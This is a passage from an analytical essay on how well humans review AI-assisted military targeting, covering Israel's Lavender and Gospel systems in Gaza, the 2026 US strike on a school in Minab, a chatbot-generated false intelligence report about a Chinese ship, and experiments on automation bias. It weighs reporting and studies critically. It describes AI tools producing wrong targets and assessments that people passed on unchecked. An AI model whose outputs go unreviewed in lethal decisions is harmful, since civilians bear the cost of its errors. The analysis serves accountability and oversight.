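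The officers also described pressure from above. One said superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian's report. That report draws on the same six interviews, so it is not separate evidence. A member of the unit that used the Gospel to produce targets told +972 that staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that the army judged them by how many they produced. Reviewers in that position may have formal authority to reject a target, but each rejection counts against them.

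Trust in the machine also contributed. Arab News quotes an officer who thought the AI more reliable than a grieving human, since everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But even a suspicious officer could not have done much in 20 seconds without the raw intelligence. If the testimony is accurate, the cause was mainly organisational, because an officer with an hour, access to the underlying reports and permission to refuse would probably have caught many more errors.

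### What a check of sex can catch

Checking that a target is male can catch some errors. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad consist almost entirely of men, so a woman on the list is very probably a mistake. She might be using a phone that once belonged to a suspect, or the database might have attached the wrong record to her name.

The same check misses any mistake in which the person wrongly marked is a man. He may have the suspect's old phone or a similar name, or he may have been in a WhatsApp group with a cousin who is a militant. Abraham's sources said that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. Fortune also reports that the data used to train the system included civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A program trained on such examples may mark other rescue workers, most of whom are also men.

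Abraham's sources said that the army knew Lavender made what it regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that the figure came from intelligence staff, who checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, put its accuracy at 90%, and then approved it for extensive use. If Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are errors, a check that each target is male catches only the women among the 100. If ten are women, 90 errors remain among 990 names, or about 9%. If half are women, 50 errors remain among 950 names, or about 5%. The true rate is probably nearer 9%, because the clues that raise a person's score mostly pick out men.

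Lavender's list peaked at 37,000 names, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate is uncertain. It measures errors by the army's own definition of a militant, and if that definition was loose enough to include a civil defence worker, the sample would have counted him as correctly marked. The rate may also have changed. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) notes the allegation that the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, widened Lavender's search criteria in the first weeks of the war. Wider criteria bring in weaker matches, so a sample taken before the change would overstate the system's later accuracy.

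The equivalent in the depot case would be an officer who approves the agent's proposal after confirming only that the depot is on the Army's network. That check could have led to a refusal, but it has almost nothing to do with whether there is an intruder.

### From a name to a strike

The officer spent the 20 seconds only on approving a person as a target. Staff could have spent much longer on the strike as a whole, since somebody still had to locate the person, estimate the civilian deaths and choose a weapon. Headlines about bombings approved in 20 seconds tend to leave out these other stages.

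But the later stages mostly checked other things. Where's Daddy? helped to establish whether the marked man had come home, and the casualty estimate covered who else might be there. Neither would show that he was a rescue worker. A wrong name that passed the first check could therefore pass several more accurate checks and lead to a precise strike on the wrong man. One of Dwoskin's sources described something close to this. Soldiers used facial recognition to match people in their homes to photographs in the Lavender database. The matches seemed correct, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed these people were still active militants.

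The later checks also had weaknesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays a source's account of strikes on houses when the target was not at home. A soldier told Dwoskin about a program that estimated how full buildings were in part of northern Gaza by counting the phones that connected to a nearby tower. If the estimate was 25% of normal occupancy or less, the screen showed green and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate, though much slower.

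Orders also shaped these stages. One source told +972 that a general directive, "Collateral Damage 5", authorised strikes on every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A security official recalled that in earlier campaigns a house with that label was not always approved, and that the army normally carried out such strikes only against senior commanders. Under the directive, a reviewer could confirm that the number was within the limit and approve the strike without considering whether the target justified those deaths.

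Many of the deaths may therefore have had nothing to do with mistaken identity. When commanders had decided in advance to accept the deaths of a militant's family, a perfect check of his identity would not have saved the family. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel, and no public record shows how many died because a reviewer approved a wrong name.

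### The IDF's reply

The IDF rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that what the journalists called a system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further IDF restrictions.

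The IDF also said in the statement that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that Israel's policy on this did not change during the war. According to the IDF, staff must individually assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said commanders make that judgement based on what they know before the strike, not on the result. The IDF also said that it reviews targets before strikes and chooses munitions to suit the surroundings, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft can also drop unguided bombs accurately. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields, said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

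Most of this concerns what procedures require, while the officers were describing what they did, so both accounts could be true. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles them by suggesting that the army built the tools to support analysts, but that in the fury after 7 October they became a means of validating targets. He points out that the IDF never explicitly denied the 20 seconds, and he doubts that its few lawyers could have reviewed targets diligently at the pace of the first week. However, Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, says that lawyers and commanders did sometimes send the machine's proposals back.

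A former military lawyer named Cox attacked this reading in a reply beneath Elliott's article. He said that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target file, that commanders can learn to apply the law themselves, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony too readily. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF cares about the law and uses technology to comply with it. Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers doesn't prove that targets get too little scrutiny. But he also said that he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, very often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians. His own experience suggests that an army that cuts expert review will miss some of these problems.

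The two sides disagree about what Lavender was. The IDF denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, while three people familiar with the systems told Dwoskin that Lavender scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. Lavender could be a database and still contain such scores, but then the IDF's denial would be misleading.

### Three minutes, five hours or no check at all

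Dwoskin spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Her account is less uniform than Abraham's. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take them from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and an analyst with five hours could check a recommendation carefully.

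Yet the same article reports that the army cut back its review. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and two people said it reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

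Commanders could not easily correct for this. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander might then approve a target believing that an analyst had already done the difficult analysis. Unit 8200 had also cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers. An internal audit had found that some of the unit's language software misunderstood slang, and a reviewer without good Arabic would have struggled to notice such errors.

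Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin read Dwoskin's article differently. In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, they write that the initial reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

The first part of this goes further than the article does. Dwoskin's figures are good evidence that not every reviewer had only seconds, but Abraham's officer described a habit rather than a time limit, and Dwoskin's own sources confirm that reviewers sometimes checked only the target's sex. It is hard to see why that would take three minutes. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, in which case 20 seconds, three minutes and five hours could all be accurate.

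The second part is more persuasive, but it helps the critics. If commanders decide how confident the machine must be and how much corroboration is enough, they have also decided roughly how many mistakes to accept. The analyst then only confirms that a case meets the standard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin offer this as an alternative to the explanation that reviewers are hurried, but it closely resembles the claim that orders leave reviewers little to judge. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made much the same point to +972 in 2024, saying that how the army used these systems depended on human decisions.

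### Testimony from 2024 to 2026

Goodfriend's interviews for the London Review of Books are some of the most useful evidence, because she found her own sources among intelligence veterans. One reservist, whom she calls David, said that the army converted his surveillance unit into a targeting unit as soon as the war began. His commander wanted to show results so that the military leadership would support the unit's work. People the team had been watching became possible targets, including many who had no part in Hamas's military operations. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. David said little about how long anyone looked at a name, but his account supports the claim about pressure from above.

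In December 2025, Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that 20-second approvals would make meaningful human input nearly impossible. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* reports that he also thought there were too many targets to verify properly. Lubin spoke under his own name and knows the profession, but his view is an expert's inference from the published reports, not testimony about how the reviews were carried out.

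The largest new body of testimony is *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It uses interviews with 24 anonymous sources, according to Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), a translated Guardian editorial. Israeli leaders have called the film an invented story. The editorial says the film builds on earlier reports by +972, Local Call and the Guardian, and Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza*, also separates its new material from what was already known. The film has many more sources than the six in the earlier investigation, but Abraham worked on both, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

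Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *'NAZA'* that the film shows the killing of civilians to have been calculated and intentional. According to the editorial, the system warned its users that women and children would die in large numbers, the users told themselves that someone else was responsible, and some were proud of their work. If that is right, these reviewers did not lack information, and more time might have changed little. They lacked something closer to the fourth requirement that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer, which is wanting to reduce the risk.

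*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. This legal judgement could be correct whether a typical review lasted 20 seconds or an hour.

### The records that would settle the dispute

The IDF has publicly acknowledged using the Gospel to produce targets faster. It says it keeps a database on suspected operatives and requires analysts to examine each target independently. It has also published the number of targets it struck. These facts establish that the army was reviewing targets very quickly, but not how well it reviewed them.

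Nearly all the evidence about the quality of the review comes from anonymous sources. The best-supported claim is that the army loosened its checks in the first weeks, because Abraham, Dwoskin and Goodfriend each heard versions of it, although some sources may have spoken to more than one of them. The 20-second figure still depends on one officer's account. Several sources mention the 10% error rate, but nobody has published the study behind it.

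RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The IDF probably has much of what an investigator would need. The orders in force each week would show how much corroboration the army required and what score it treated as sufficient. The sampling study would show how many cases staff checked, when, and whom they counted as a militant. If the software logged when analysts opened and approved each file, and whether they clicked through to the underlying intelligence, those logs could quickly settle whether reviews took seconds or hours.

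The record of names that analysts turned down might be the most revealing. If they had many different reasons, such as an old phone record or a source who had confused two brothers, at least some of them were really checking. The officer's account would be very hard to dispute if almost everyone they turned down was a woman.

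## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the view that data and software are to blame

In Gaza, an analyst with enough time could at least open the intelligence behind a name and ask why Lavender had marked it. But sometimes the intelligence itself is wrong and nothing on the screen shows the error, so a careful officer will approve the same target as a careless one. People who explain failed reviews this way argue that reviewers can only judge the record in front of them. They want better data, better software and more checking by machines, and expect little from telling reviewers to be more vigilant.

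The main example for those who blame data and software is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war in 2026. Their argument about software is older than the strike and grew out of accidents that other people had blamed on crews.

### Ding's argument about how the military buys software

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that studies of military accidents focus too much on what happens after a system enters service. By then, designers have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90% of those decisions in the concept stage.

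The US military has typically developed software on the waterfall model, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it try it only near the end. Ding thinks this causes accidents in three ways. Displays and controls are confusing because no user tried them early enough. When testing does expose a hazard, it is too late and too expensive to redesign the system. Developers also fail to learn how crews will use the system. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

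Ding blames the USS Vincennes' attack on an Iranian airliner on the design of the ship's display, while others blame the crew's stress. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during the fight the crew had to compare altitude readings from different moments and calculate the change in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. By one reconstruction, the computer also gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the Navy aircraft instead. The 153-page official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

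In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen navigation system had a backup mode in which several stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The commander had got used to running the ship in that mode, partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions. People may work around software they can't understand, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. In this case the workaround removed built-in safeguards.

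Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had built the flight-planning tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the tool struggled with the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding accepts that the Patriot crews who hit friendly aircraft in 2003 were inexperienced and relied too much on the machine. He doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because the system's trouble telling friend from foe left operators very little time or information to overrule it. He calls greater adaptability by operators an "end-of-pipe solution" and would rather remove the hazard during development.

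Ding chose accidents that other scholars usually attribute to complexity or poor training, which makes the test harder for his own theory. Even so, his cases can't show how much the waterfall model raises the risk. It was the normal way to develop military software, so almost any accident of the period would involve a system built that way, and he does not compare accident rates with those of systems built in other ways. The Kabul airlift was a single mission, as he acknowledges, and a software fault there would have had much milder consequences than a missile launch. He is more convincing on the narrower point that, in each of the three accidents, people who knew the system had foreseen at least some of the hazards but had no good way to get them fixed through the development process. Something similar seems to have happened with the record on Minab.

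### The school and the database entry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the time at around 10:45.

Counts of the dead differ. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and The Inquirer both reported at least 175 deaths, and The Intercept added that most were children. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data*. Iranian state media later reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults, and Egypt Independent repeats that toll. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*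 gives the lowest figure for children, an estimated 120.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as one site. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, says that a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack.

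At least one American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. When the war began, officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

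The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 a government watchdog reported long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. This fits Ding's third path to an accident, in which an institution fails to remove a known hazard.

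The agency had also concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less priority, The New York Times (2026) reports. The military believed that the Minab site was a naval base. An entry on a minor base could easily go unchecked for years, and it became urgent when President Donald Trump made Iran's navy a top target.

Old pictures may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the pictures were newer than the fence and probably showed some signs of the school, which somebody still had to notice and interpret. Evidence of the school was also available outside the classified systems. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reproduces a Reuters investigation that found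 the school's own website.

### What is known of the inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Nearly everything known about its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets, usually anonymously.

Preliminary findings that the United States was responsible reached the press by 11 March. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation that included interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the results in April. An official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers, and so needed more examination. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into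 Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which repeats the Bloomberg story, says the report had been nearly finished for months. The elections are over, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

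According to all the leaks, the intelligence was out of date. The leaks are less reliable on who was at fault, because the people who kept the database, those who chose the targets and the companies that sold the software would each prefer that someone else be blamed. The full report might show who opened the database entry for Minab before the strike and what they could see.

### The part played by Maven

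The US military planned much of the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. According to the New York Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

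The claim that American forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day should be treated with caution, because The Decoder writes that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000. Commanders may have rejected some suggestions or taken targets from elsewhere, so the number struck could differ. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. By any of these counts, the Minab compound was one of a great many targets.

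None of this establishes that Maven proposed the school. The compound may have been on American lists long before the software existed. It may also have been a late addition. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and public accounts since then have supported two different conclusions.

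### Humans at fault, or haste and machines

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who told Semafor that people were responsible. By their account, the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It had probably been on a list that the military compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Analysts either failed to notice the changes at the site or noticed them but did not get them into the database.

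Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Even Iranian business listings included the school. The argument holds for an AI system that somebody has told to search the internet. A system that works only from the targeting database would have repeated the mistake, and might have made it more persuasive by adding a neat summary and a recommended weapon.

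Bloomberg's sources describe the inquiry differently. In Chennamkulath's summary, it identified a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. On this reading, the error was old, but the speed of the campaign and people's confidence in the software removed the checks that would have exposed it.

Both accounts can be right, because the first explains how the error entered the target list and the second explains why it stayed there. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare older and newer images and pick out changes. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The weakness of this arrangement is that the software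 that could have revealed the anomaly ran only if a person already suspected one, and a reviewer with the old record had little reason to.

The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. If it did, the vetting missed a school with a fence, a playground and a website, which would be strong evidence either that the data was to blame or that the vetting was very poor. If it did not, commanders skipped the check most likely to catch the error, and outdated data is only part of the explanation.

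CNN's reporting, as relayed by The New Arab, is that the US ignored intelligence warnings before the strike, which suggests that commanders were at fault. Analysts could not update all of the information before the attacks began, and one source said that officials understood the mistake within days: "It was obviously old info." The mistake may not have been obvious beforehand, however, and the commanders' responsibility depends heavily on what the warnings covered. If the warnings were only that some entries were out of date, a reviewer would not have known which ones, although commanders could have held back strikes on every site that nobody had recently checked. A warning about Minab in particular should have stopped the strike.

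The claim that reviewers can only judge the record in front of them seems too simple, because commanders who know that a record may be stale can delay, ask for a new image or remove the target from the first day's list. They usually have time to do this because a fixed base will still be there next week, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide quickly.

As with the outdated inventory in the depot case, another hour with the same database entry would probably have changed nothing in Minab. If reviewers had also used that hour to search the web, they might well have saved the school. Time and data are therefore hard to separate, because reviewers need time mainly to look for evidence that isn't already in the file. How many hours it would take to review 1,000 targets is a separate question, but the pace of the first day can't have encouraged anyone to look for more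 evidence.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of Project Maven, rejects poor data as a defense of the command, and told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. But he also described targeting as a moribund profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Data goes out of date when nobody is assigned to update it, so an apparent software failure may be a staff shortage. He also told Semafor that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review, so his views partly support both sides of the debate.

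### Checking the record with another machine

Those who blame the data mostly want to connect the databases and add more AI. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the data with public services such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since unveiled a similar initiative for AI agents. Central Command reportedly responded in part by using AI to re-verify intelligence.

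A second check adds most when it can go wrong for different reasons from the first, so the source of a checking program's information can matter more than the program's sophistication. In an invented example, 1,000 targets include ten with outdated entries, and planners have missed all ten. A program that compares each target with the same database will approve all ten because they match. A different program consults current maps and business listings, catches seven of the ten, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. Reviewers would then have about 27 cases to examine, including seven real errors, and the program would still miss three outdated entries.

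A program that uses the same records can sometimes be useful. If the planners' images already showed the fence and the playground, a program that examined them closely might have flagged what a hurried person missed. The government also already had the 2019 note, and a program that could search every intelligence tool might have found it in seconds. But a program that reads the database label first may interpret everything else to fit it, and mistake a playground for a parade ground. A fairer test would be to have the program describe the site before it sees the label.

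Image recognition has limits too. Air Force Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, though the figure is some years old and newer software is probably better. The article also quotes a Ukrainian soldier, Matviyuk, who said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. A school with a marked playground should be easier to recognize, since nobody was trying to hide it.

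Public sources have the opposite problem, because an enemy can edit them. If American forces automatically removed every site that a map listed as a school, an enemy could protect its barracks by changing a few listings. A mismatch between the map and the target list should therefore lead to an investigation, for example with a new satellite image, and a person has to decide what the result means. The proposal amounts to an audit of the target list that escalates mismatches to a human reviewer. Better data would make the flags more useful, but the military would still depend on the reviewer having the time and the will to follow them up.

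### A false report about a Chinese ship

A near miss in the same war complicates the view that more AI is the answer. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and it had misidentified the material. American forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

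Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a summary by the news agency AFP, reports that officials called the operation off after determining that the chatbot was wrong. The article does not explain what made them look again, and CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment.

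In Minab, the record was out of date and software may have passed the error on faster, whereas in the ship case the software introduced the error. Newer databases would not have prevented this, and a second chatbot might have repeated the mistake if it had worked from the same description of the cargo. The analyst was the first to review the chatbot's answer and made a commission error by passing it on. Everyone who then received the report saw an intelligence assessment and may not have known that it was based on a chatbot's guess. Commanders in Gaza had a similar problem when they could not tell from the reports they received whether a finding came from an algorithm.

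Somebody later in the process caught the mistake, so the case also counts against the idea that people under wartime pressure will approve whatever reaches them. It may have helped that there was only one ship. A plan to board a Chinese vessel over nuclear cargo would attract senior attention and hard questions, while the Minab compound was among perhaps a thousand targets that day and looked like an ordinary naval base. It would be useful to know whether a routine check of the original intelligence exposed the error or one official happened to have doubts, because the military can require a check for every such report but can't count on an official having doubts.

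## Experiments on trust and the view that trained people review well

Some researchers think training can produce doubts like those of the official who may have stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. In their view, automation bias varies a lot between people, and those who understand a machine can learn calibrated trust, relying on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. They also take algorithm aversion more seriously than most critics of military AI do, because a reviewer who blocks sound proposals in a war can also get people killed.

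The best evidence for the view that trained people review well is an experiment in which cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public did. Experiments have an advantage over cases like Minab because the researchers know the right answer and can vary one thing at a time, but the participants know that nobody will die.

### The USS Vincennes

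The USS Vincennes is the usual example of a crew making a mistake when its machine was right. In 1988 it shot down an Iranian airliner, although its Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues explain that the crew was under great stress because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

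Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, which would be algorithm aversion. In an earlier brief, Kahn and two other colleagues write only that the crew did not seem to recognise it. Given the display problems that Ding describes, a misreading seems more likely, and a sailor who misreads the altitude may still trust the machine completely.

The case is also an imperfect guide to audits, because the crew chose to shoot when the system's data weighed against it. Requiring both the machine and a person to agree before firing would probably have saved the airliner. In an escalated audit, a reviewer averse to the machine's advice would instead do harm by blocking a necessary action, such as a shot at a real missile.

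### How the Navy and the Army used similar machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot. The two systems do much the same job with similar levels of automation, so large differences in how crews use them probably come from differences between the two services.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy tends to rely on its sailors more than on automation. Several qualified people help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Crews can also automate individual parts of identification, for example by letting Aegis send IFF queries within a certain area but not decide what each track is. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, and told crews who got no reply to put as many aircraft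 as possible onto the contact.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Together with their rote training, this gave crews little practice in questioning the system.

The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can teach its people to place more or less trust in much the same machine. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. The brief does not compare how often the two services made mistakes, and Patriot crews faced more ballistic missiles, which are the best reason for using automatic mode. The Navy manual also required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct IFF reply. A sailor could therefore doubt the equipment, as the manual advised, and still fire on a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

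Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe. A month after their brief appeared, the USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy jet. Its crew had wrongly trusted the IFF system, which is close to the mistake the old manual had warned about.

### Students, pilots and a false engine fire

Psychologists began writing about automation bias in the 1990s, mostly because of what they saw in simulated cockpits. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a journal article on Skitka's flying experiment, in which an automated aid led students into new errors.

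Error rates in that experiment varied widely between students. According to Skitka's report to NASA, nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, while about as many followed two or fewer. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that automation bias is not universal, and training might reduce it.

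Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots, who were highly trained and used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

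This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with optimism about training, because the pilots knew the right rule and still broke it. It suggests that teaching reviewers when to distrust a machine will help little unless they also form a habit of checking. The equipment matters too. In a separate study by other researchers, 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

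### Nine countries and a little knowledge

Experiments on automation bias have mostly been small and American. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to learn whether people's background in AI changes how they use its advice.

The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a "team member" made a recommendation, and the participants could keep their answer or change it. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation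 was correct.

Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more recognise its limits.

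The pattern is plausible, but the study measured switching, and switching is often right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who do barely better than guessing have good reason to listen to a team member. The 16% figure also describes an end of the scale with few people in it, since only 25 of about 9,000 gave fully correct answers to both quiz questions about AI. The researchers could not assign people a background in AI, so something else about the knowledgeable participants, such as confidence, may explain why they switched less.

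The study offers little evidence that people simply prefer machines. When the survey described the team member as extensively tested, participants switched their answers most often on the human analyst's advice. They preferred the AI only when both were described as still undergoing testing.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to West Point cadets. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They analysed only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones a key feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could have checked the advice by eye.

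| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Modelled rate where the advice was wrong (870 trials across both groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

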